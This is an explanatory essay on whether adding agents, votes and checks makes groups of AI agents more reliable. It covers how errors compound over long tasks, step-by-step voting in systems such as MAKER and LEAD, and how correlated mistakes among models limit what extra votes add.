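# Redundancy and verification in groups of AI agents with limited reasoning and context

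## What limited agents are and how their errors add up

An AI agent is a language model with a task, some tools and a record of what it has seen so far. It works in steps, calling a tool and reading the result before it continues. In a group, several agents share one task. Every agent makes mistakes, so designers often add redundancy, which means more agents, messages or checks than the task would need if nothing went wrong. Redundancy sometimes makes the group more reliable than its best member, but it can also add expense without improving reliability.

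Groups of agents already do very long tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The proof is formal in that it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier formal proof, and otherwise left the agents to organise themselves. The agents claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database. In early attempts at the first formal proof, agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

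Microsoft offers, through an early-access programme, a mode called Critique for Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot. A GPT model from OpenAI writes the report, and a Claude model from Anthropic then makes a second pass over it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog (gauravanand, 2026), reports that on 100 research tasks Critique scored 2.58 points higher than single-model Researcher on factual accuracy and 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth. An AI model, GPT-5.2, did the grading. The post does not compare Critique with a single model that revises its own draft, so some of the gain may come from the extra pass and not from the second model.

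Firms have reason to want such checks. In a survey by the research company GWI, 56% of UK business leaders said they had based a major decision on something an AI told them, only to find out later that it was wrong or misleading (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*).

### Four limits

A limited agent is one whose judgement, information, time or permissions keep it from always finding the right answer. An agent with poor judgement can have every relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. An agent short of information may reason well, but from incomplete facts. Time here means any budget that can run out, whether hours, money or computation. Permissions determine what the agent may use. For example, the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had no internet access, so they could not look up a missing argument.

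Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give a more formal version in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. For a given set of goals, they call an agent bounded if limits on its knowledge, design, resources or available actions keep it from reaching every one of those goals perfectly, or from pursuing them without cost. Whether an agent is bounded therefore depends on the task. A pocket calculator, for example, is nearly perfect at arithmetic but useless for proving theorems. In their chess example, one agent plays from a stored table of positions and the best move found so far in each, while another searches ahead from the current position. Extra thinking time improves the second agent's play but not the first's, which needs more stored positions. Redundancy, like any other remedy, helps only if it addresses the right limit. Five agents that all lack the same document will not make up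 for it by conferring.

The information limit is unusual in language models because a model carries no memory of its own from one call to the next. At each step, the program around it sends it text containing the instructions, the earlier actions and their results. This text is the model's context, which AI Engineer describes as "the input available to a model for its current decision". The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Anything outside the context has no effect on the step unless the agent fetches it with a tool, and the model's work tends to get worse in long contexts even when everything fits.

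The content of an agent's context can matter more than its length. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b work through a calculation of 196 dependent steps. Success collapsed when they left the model's own earlier reasoning out of its context, even though the model, instructions and input stayed the same.

The idea of a decision maker with limits of this sort goes back to Herbert Simon. In the 1930s, Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly, and the two heads seemed to agree on the aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. Simon (1978) explains in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that they could not use the textbook method of comparing what an extra dollar achieved in each use, because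 nobody could measure that. He called the general condition bounded rationality. People do not know all their options and cannot work out all the consequences, so they "satisfice", meaning they search only until they find an option that meets some standard they have set.

Simon also argued that one way to make an impossible decision possible is to divide it among specialists and connect them by lines of communication and authority. He described modern organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". The playground example shows a drawback of this division, because each man judged the budget by his own part of the job. The public works man saw a green space in a grey city, while the recreation man saw a place for children to play with adult guidance. When a coordinator hands out subtasks to agents, each agent may likewise judge the whole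 task by its own part.

### How errors compound

An error rate of one in a hundred sounds harmless until the task has a hundred steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, then its chance of finishing t steps without error is p^t. For p = 0.99 and t = 100 this is about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task, H, that an agent can finish with a given chance of success s:

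H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without error | Steps at which the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. So a mechanism that caught nine errors in ten at every step would raise the success rate on the 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

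The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The first assumption failed in their own experiment. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the models received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas at a constant 99% accuracy per turn the fall would have taken 69. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Using larger models did not remove this effect, but models that reason before answering did not show it. The formula p^t therefore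 overestimates the success of an agent whose mistakes make later mistakes more likely.

The formula can also look too pessimistic. Pai and Xian's calculation was MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly from call to call. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 196 steps should succeed about 14% of the time. In the better of two hosting arrangements, 34 runs produced a code and 21 of those codes were right, a success rate of 62%, which corresponds to about 99.75% per step. Another 71 runs in that arrangement never produced a code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, or about 99.2% per step. I don't think this refutes the formula, because a difference of half a percentage point in step accuracy, which few tests could detect,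 is enough to separate a fairly dependable agent from a poor one.

The second assumption fails when something catches an error before the next step builds on it. In the Fermat project, Lean rejected a faulty proof and the agent tried again, so the mistake didn't spread. By the formula, a proof that long would have almost no chance of being correct without such checks.

### Three kinds of redundancy

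Several agents can each do the same work from the beginning, and a person or program then compares or combines their results. This guards against chance errors in a single attempt, such as a miscalculation or an unlucky choice of where to search. Microsoft's Researcher does this in a mode called Council, where an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report. According to gauravanand, a third model then explains where the two reports agree and differ. A designer can also have several agents do every small step of a task and vote on each result.

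In a separate check, one agent produces the work and a checker, meaning an agent or program that did not produce it, judges the result. The check is meant to catch errors that the first agent does not notice. It can take less work than doing the job again, since following a finished proof is usually easier than finding one. Critique and Lean are both separate checks, although Lean applies fixed rules and Critique relies on another model's judgement.

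Finally, sending the same information by more than one route protects against loss and distortion when one agent hands work to another. A helper in the Fermat team could learn that a lemma was finished by reading the database log or by finding the proof in the shared code repository, so it could avoid proving the lemma again even if the log entry was missing.

In practice, people confuse repeating work with checking it. In a survey by Databox, a software vendor, 37% of business users had put the same question to a different AI in the past 30 days and counted this as verification. Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. If two AIs agree, both may be right or both may have made the same mistake, and recalculating from the source data can show which.

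### Slips and misconceptions

Whether another attempt helps depends on the kind of error. A slip is a random error that the same agent would probably avoid if it tried again. A misconception is an error that the agent repeats because something in its training, instructions or information causes it.

The MD5 runs contain something close to each. In the hardest version of the test, Pai and Xian had a second copy of the model do the arithmetic. Its typical error was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32 when a sum grew too large, and taking the majority of three attempts removed most of these errors. In seven long runs, the model that directed the calculation skipped from round 39 to round 48, which happened in none of the successful runs. Random forgetting would have scattered the gaps across all 64 rounds. Other runs passed through the same rounds without trouble, so the skip is a strong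 tendency but doesn't happen every time.

Most real errors probably lie somewhere between the two, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure where. It runs one fixed model many times on the same task and splits the error into bias, which remains in the model's average or most common answer, and variance, which changes from run to run. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". An agent that only slips would score near 1, and an agent with only misconceptions would score 0.

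An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose two agents both score 80%, but one has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while the other always solves the same 80 tasks in 100 and fails the other 20. If each gets a second try and somebody can recognise a right answer, the first agent solves 96% of the tasks and the second still solves 80%. The two can only be told apart by running them repeatedly on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure for this called outcome consistency, which is whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on repeated attempts at the same task. Users welcome consistency, but another try by the same agent won't fix a consistent failure. A different agent might fix it, provided it doesn't share the misconception.

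### False accepts, false rejects and the bill

Checkers make errors too. They can pass wrong work, which is called a false accept, or reject correct work, which is called a false reject. Suppose a group produces 100 pieces of work, 20 of them wrong, and its checker passes a quarter of the wrong ones and rejects a tenth of the correct ones. The checker passes 72 correct pieces and 5 wrong ones, so the share of wrong work falls from 20% to about 6.5%. It also sends back 23 pieces, 8 of which were correct.

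A false reject wastes time and money, and may lead an agent to replace correct work with something wrong. A false accept passes a mistake to the next step marked as approved, so whoever handles it next has less reason to check it. The Lean proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but few tasks have a checker that reliable.

Even a group that makes no such errors costs more to run than a single agent. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), two models each built 50 web applications, alone and as the leader of a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, largely because each subagent has its own context, which the system resends on every call. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, a rise from 77.6% to 84.9% for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. The same model working alone at maximum effort scored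 89%, but cost $4.82 per application, compared with $3.07 for the medium-effort team. For Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, a team raised the cost from about $24 to $122 and the score by 3.4 points, a gain that may be due to chance. Vals AI ran each set-up once, on one kind of work, and the teams mostly divided the work instead of repeating it, so the results are better evidence of the cost of coordination than of the value of redundancy. Teams seem to cost more in general, since Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that they usually use three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) as single agents for equivalent tasks.

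The fair comparison for a redundant group is therefore the best single agent with the same budget. When does the extra work make the group more reliable than that agent, and when does it only increase spending or create false confidence because two answers agree but are both wrong?

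## Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each

Engineers worked out when repeated work pays off long before there were language models. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting whatever result most of them gave. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. With three machines, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is the accuracy of the majority:

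3p² − 2p³

Three machines that are each right 90% of the time give a majority that is right 97.2% of the time. If each is right 99% of the time, the majority's error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. Voting changes nothing when each machine is right 50% of the time, and it lowers accuracy below that. For example, three machines that are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right 35% of the time.

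Engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed it in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* for computers that nobody could repair during operation, such as those in spacecraft. Their basic calculation assumes that the modules are equally reliable and fail independently, and that the circuit counting the votes never fails. The outputs are also binary, so two wrong modules always agree. Agents can usually be wrong in many ways, so two wrong answers may differ, which makes the formula a little pessimistic for them.

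Lyons and Vanderkulk also showed that the size of the unit being copied matters. If a computer has a 37% chance of completing its mission, running three copies of it and voting at the end lowers the chance to 31%. Dividing the computer into 60 equal modules, tripling each one and voting after each raises the chance to 95%. A single module is right about 98% of the time, so the majority of its three copies is almost always right, and the vote corrects an error before it reaches the next module.

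### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did the same with language models. Their system, MAKER, comes from the AI lab of the IT services company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models working alone had high success rates with five or six disks, but their success rates fell to zero beyond that.

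MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, whose context contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the following agent starts from that position without seeing any other history. The millionth agent therefore works under much the same conditions as the first. This avoids the problem Sinha and colleagues found, where mistakes in the record made later mistakes more likely. However, an agent that receives a wrong position cannot tell that it is wrong.

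The system has to get every position right before passing it on, so it uses a voting rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. It asks for the same move several times, in separate calls, and counts identical replies. It stops when one reply has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, a step takes three calls when the first three replies agree, and at least five when they split two to one.

Before counting a reply, MAKER checks it for signs that the model was confused, and asks again if the reply is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed in early trials that a model sometimes repeated the same reasoning over and over after making a mistake. In one reply, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, concluded that three moves were legal where the strategy allows only one, and kept reconsidering the problem until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.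 A reply to a similar step without this confusion took 256 tokens. MAKER asks again instead of repairing a badly formatted answer, as many systems would, because each step is so small that a new attempt takes little compute.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that there is only one wrong answer for it to compete with. This is the worst case, since wrong votes spread over several answers would do less harm. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The second contains k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. That ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, and it gives the probability that the vote picks the right answer:

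P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If all s steps have the same p and their errors are independent, the probability of finishing the whole task without an error is

P(task) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.99 and the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the formulas give these results:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Wrong decisions | Chance of no error in the whole task |
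|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

At k = 3 the system makes about one wrong decision per million, and the task has about a million steps, so it still fails more often than not. Raising k to 4 almost removes the risk. Even at k = 3, the rule is far more accurate than a plain majority of three, which would be wrong about once in 3,400 steps for nearly the same number of calls. The difference is that first-to-ahead-by-3 voting continues after a two-to-one split, which a plain majority would accept.

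The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. A task twice as long tolerates half the error rate per step, but each extra vote in the lead divides that error rate by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in the example. One more vote is therefore enough for a task about 99 times as long. For a target probability of success t, Meyerson and colleagues give the smallest sufficient lead as

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

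and for long tasks this grows with the logarithm of s. Total cost grows in proportion to s times ln s. The votes on a step can run in parallel, so the time needed grows only with s.

Giving each agent more steps spoils this. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match in full, and a reply that covers m steps is entirely right with probability p^m. If c is the price of generating one step, the expected cost of the whole task is roughly

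c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

The term p^(m−1) in the denominator makes the cost grow exponentially with m, the number of steps each agent handles. At 99% accuracy and a fixed lead, using agents that handle 100 steps each costs 2.7 times as much as using agents that handle one. At 1,000 steps each, it costs about 23,000 times as much, because only about one reply in 23,000 would be free of errors and the system would also pay for the rest. Lyons and Vanderkulk's 60 modules were more reliable than three whole computers for a similar reason.

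MAKER needs only a few votes partly because an ordinary program counts them reliably. When von Neumann assumed that the parts counting the votes could also fail, he calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have to carry every signal on about 14,000 parallel lines.

### The run of a million steps

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on random steps of the puzzle. Small models without reasoning training did about as well per step as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed with more disks. They picked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. Even a reasoning model that never made a mistake would have cost more, because the task takes at least a million calls. In two separate runs of gpt-4.1-mini over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, which is encouraging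 because the method depends on errors not repeating.

The experiment used k = 3 and a target success probability of 95%. By the formula, this requires at least 99.6% accuracy per step. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A single success is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed. The voting records are better evidence because they cover a million decisions. After the third round of votes, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

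Step 10,241 was an exception, taking 18 rounds of voting before the right answer led by three. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took the bottom disk for the top one and made an illegal move with disk 13. Two wrong answers shared this move and differed only in where they wrote disk 13 in the new position. MAKER compares the position as well as the move, so it counted them as different answers. Counting moves alone would have combined their votes, making it harder for the right answer to gain a three-vote lead. The right answer's lead kept growing in further samples drawn after the decision.

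They also tested the effect of discarding suspect replies. In the first two rounds they let replies run to 2,048 tokens to see what the stricter limit would have removed. The error rate rose steeply once replies passed about 700 tokens, to around 1 in 10, compared with something like 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that removing them barely changed the average accuracy and did not change the k they needed. But it mattered for double errors, which are steps on which both of the first two votes were wrong. If errors were independent, the entire run should have had one or two double errors. With the long limit it had many more, especially when a program repaired badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them. Discarding the suspect replies removed some of the excess. Such a filter is worth having even if it does little for average accuracy, because repeated errors on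 the same step can win a vote.

### What the designers supplied

The designers gave the agents a complete procedure for solving the puzzle in their instructions: if the last move did not involve disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. The designers also decided what counted as a step. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post announcing the result, describes the agents' work as "flawless execution of a known plan".

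Because the procedure was known, the researchers could compute the right answer to every step, measure p in advance and set k accordingly. Most real tasks have no such answer key, so a designer would have to guess p or estimate it from a hand-checked sample.

The comparison with the best single agent is also less favourable than it looks, because a single agent allowed to write code could solve the puzzle with a short program. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and reply that they wanted to study how far language models can carry out instructions without tools. The experiment does show this, but using a million agents would waste money if the goal were only to move the 20 disks.

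The need for exact matching also restricts the method. Two agents can write the same move identically, but they will rarely write the same paragraph or program word for word. For such tasks, a system must decide when differently written answers mean the same thing, and it can also get this wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues began to remove these restrictions. In a preliminary experiment, some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication can still be divided in an obvious way and has a single right answer, so this is only a modest step towards ordinary work.

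### Steps on which the wrong answer wins

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, more votes make the group more likely to be wrong. If the right answer has a 40% chance against a single wrong alternative, one vote is right 40% of the time, but requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. The formula for the whole task doesn't account for this problem because it uses the same p for every step, while an average accuracy of 99% may include a few steps at 40%. Von Neumann had already called a constant error rate "an unrealistic assumption", because a part may fail more often on some inputs than on others.

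The Towers of Hanoi suits voting because models tend to make random errors on it, which voting removes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a related test that used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that models could not repeat a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed on long sequences of moves, but the curve matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same voting rule on a less forgiving puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces stand in a row with one empty cell between the two groups, and the player has to swap the groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or under 200 for 13 pieces a side. As in MAKER, the agents received the strategy and each made one move. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on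 any step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One attempt per step | Voting with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Each figure is the share of 50 runs that o4-mini finished correctly. The model could not complete 195 moves under a rule that had let a weaker model complete a million. It typically miscounted when a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, leaving one out and writing down a board that was too short. On each new attempt it saw the same long row and tended to make the same mistake.

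This is the closest thing to an independent test of MAKER so far, though Pushkin and Abbé did not include MAKER's filter for suspect replies. They doubt the filter would have helped much, since a model that confidently miscounts may well give a short, tidy answer.

Their own method, LEAD, gives the agents back some of the context that MAKER takes away. It first collects several single-move replies and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model play out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before, and chooses the disputed move by a vote across these sequences. On the hardest step of the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Without the votes from different starting points, o4-mini's success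 rate with 13 pieces fell from 76% to zero.

With o4-mini, LEAD used four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. It also looks ahead only when the first replies disagree, so it can miss an error they share. On the largest puzzles the replies often agreed on a wrong move, and Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 replies per step to get enough disagreement. Mixing models may also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps. How much it helps depends on how many errors the models share.

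### Work that is less orderly than a puzzle

In ordinary tasks, voting on small steps would often miss the errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used AI judges to examine 1,122 runs and trace where they first went wrong. The judges attributed 46% of first mistakes to reasoning and planning, and 24% to actions. In MAKER's puzzle the planning was already done, but when agents have to plan for themselves, voting on each action can lead them to carry out a bad plan accurately.

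The same work casts doubt on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. In software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of this gap probably comes from hard tasks, where errors cluster whether or not one causes the next. Either way, multiplying the average accuracy of single steps poorly predicts results on such tasks, and a designer who sets k by that average will set it too low for the difficult parts.

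Agents may also be wrong about the situation they start from. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that faults entered early, mostly as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that could have prevented the failure, but no agent used it. Five agents that receive the same invented fact will probably vote for the same wrong next step. Checking the fact against the files or the database would help more than adding a sixth vote. An AI tool helped label the faults, and all the runs failed, so the study cannot show how often voting would have prevented a failure.

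*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) offers some theory for tasks whose parts depend on each other. It models a task as a network of small true-or-false claims, with checks that each link several claims. In its example, four agents each judge one line of a short proof, and further agents check whether groups of lines fit together. If a check passes, every line in the group is sound, but a failed check identifies the faulty line only when all the others are known to be sound. When an agent gives no verdict, its neighbours can therefore often fill the gap, but some clusters of claims stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run.

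Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik take their mathematics from error-correcting codes, and it covers a different kind of failure from MAKER's. They assume that agents and checks sometimes give no answer but are never wrong when they answer. This assumption suits a proof checker that runs out of time. It doesn't cover the confident miscounts that made voting fail on Checkers Jumping, or failures that several agents share.

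### The Six Sigma Agent

Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, makes a stronger claim for business tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also splits a task into small actions and votes on each. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Five agents, using models from different companies, attempt each action. A program converts their answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and groups the answers whose numbers are close, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the vote is too close, the system adds agents, up to 13. A language model then reviews the largest group and picks the answer it judges most correct and complete.

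Grouping answers by similarity deals with the problem of exact matching but introduces a new source of error. A program may group two contract clauses that differ by a single "not" because their wording is so similar.

Patel and colleagues report that the system reached 3.4 defects per million in invoice processing, customer support and contract analysis, 14,700 times better than a single agent, but these figures are projections. They write in an appendix that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which they use to calculate how often a majority would be wrong if each agent had a 5% error rate and errors were independent. The paper gives no number of actions tested. To confirm a rate of 3.4 per million by observation, they would have needed to check roughly 900,000 actions without finding an error.

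The projection also misstates the formula's result, which is about 1 defect per million for 13 agents at 5% error, not 3.4. More seriously, it assumes 13 votes on every action, but the system used more than five on only about 11% of actions. If the system adds agents only after a three-to-two split, it accepts a wrong answer that wins four to one. By the same formula, at least four of the first five votes would be wrong about 30 times per million actions, which is already too often to meet the standard.

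Patel and colleagues report observing close votes in 8% of actions for invoices, 12% for customer support and 14% for contracts. Five independent agents, each with a 5% error rate, would split three to two, or worse, about 2% of the time. The agents may have been less accurate than this calculation assumes, or the tasks may have had more than one defensible answer, as the choice between "critical" and "high" severity for a support ticket suggests. They also report that running five agents in parallel increased the waiting time by 47%, because the system has to wait for the slowest agent.

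Patel and colleagues also measured how correlated the agents' errors were, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the agents always fail together. Copies of one model scored 0.42. More randomness in the replies reduced this to 0.18, and using different model families reduced it to 0.08. They conclude that the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they seem to have solved their inequality for the wrong quantity. Solved correctly, it shows that a system of 13 agents can meet the standard only if the correlation is at most about 0.00005. At the measured 0.08, their formula for correlated errors gives about 4,000 defects per million.

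## Why agents that make the same mistakes add little as extra votes

Like the Six Sigma projection, most arguments for adding voters assume independent errors. They go back to a theorem about group decisions that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers by majority, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. If p is above one half, the group becomes more accurate as it grows, approaching 100%. Nine voters who are each right 60% of the time are right 73% of the time as a group, and 101 such voters are right 98% of the time. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the group less accurate.

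Agents that talk before voting may copy each other's mistakes, but agents that never communicate can also violate the independence condition. Models learn from overlapping text, so a question that misleads one may mislead the rest.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k agents have the same error rate, and score each agent 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let v be the variance of one agent's score across questions. Let φ (phi) be the average correlation between two agents' scores, where 0 again means independent errors. The variance of the total score is kv + k(k − 1)φv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of agents that are wrong:

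v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent agents the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent voters would carry the same information as the actual group:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ but never passes it. If φ is 0.25, a thousand agents are worth slightly less than four independent ones.

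The effective number does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote, because two groups with the same φ can differ in how often all their members fail at once. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, fills the gap for three equally accurate voters by assuming that questions vary in difficulty for all three alike, following a standard curve called a beta distribution. The majority is then right with probability

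p(p + φ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + φ(2p − 1)) / (1 + φ)

At φ = 0 this reduces to 3p² − 2p³, the formula for independent machines, and at φ = 1 it reduces to p.

| Correlation (φ) | 3 agents are worth | 9 agents are worth | Ceiling | Majority of three, each 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 95.3% |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 91.9% |
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 90.0% |

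With independent errors, a vote of three removes almost three quarters of the mistakes. At a correlation of 0.39 it removes about a fifth.

### Nine judges worth two votes

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies. Each model was given a short text and a claim, and asked whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled every item, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The test used 1,000 items from the main dataset, MNLI, and 1,000 from each of three others. SNLI sets the same task with different texts, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better, and RewardBench asks which of two AI replies is better.

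Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating each model's votes separately while keeping that model's own pattern of mistakes. The simulation also allowed for some items being harder than others, with difficulty measured by how much the human labellers disagreed.

| Dataset | φ | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best member | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
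| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a margin that could be due to chance. Five judges were already worth 1.96 votes on that dataset, and the last four together added about a fifth of a vote. Removing any one of six of the nine judges would have made the panel slightly more accurate.

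Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it would be among independent judges. All nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A system that skips further checks whenever its agents all agree would miss those errors.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving the more accurate models more weight, with weights estimated from the correct answers, raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. At its best, on AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges erred independently. A scheme that chose weights to offset overlapping errors closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench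 but did worse than plain voting on AlphaNLI. No weighting could correct the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong.

Many of the labels are open to dispute, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text. On those 51 items, an average of 35% of the human labellers chose the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure of all. The tasks are all short classifications, and the correlation may be different for long reports or code reviews.

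### Colombian law and stock prices

A legal test with newer models gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Voting, which took the models' most common answer, was right 84.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time, and three other models also beat the vote. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

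At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group collectively has the knowledge to answer them but that voting fails to extract it. The 98.4% is weak evidence for this, since 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 87% figure is more informative because it shows that the models' wrong votes do not scatter and cancel out.

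Some of the shared failures occurred because the models lacked the documents they needed. Several of the hardest questions concerned a document that the question setters had not attached, or a court ruling issued after the models were trained. None of the models had internet access, so a sixteenth model would have lacked the same documents.

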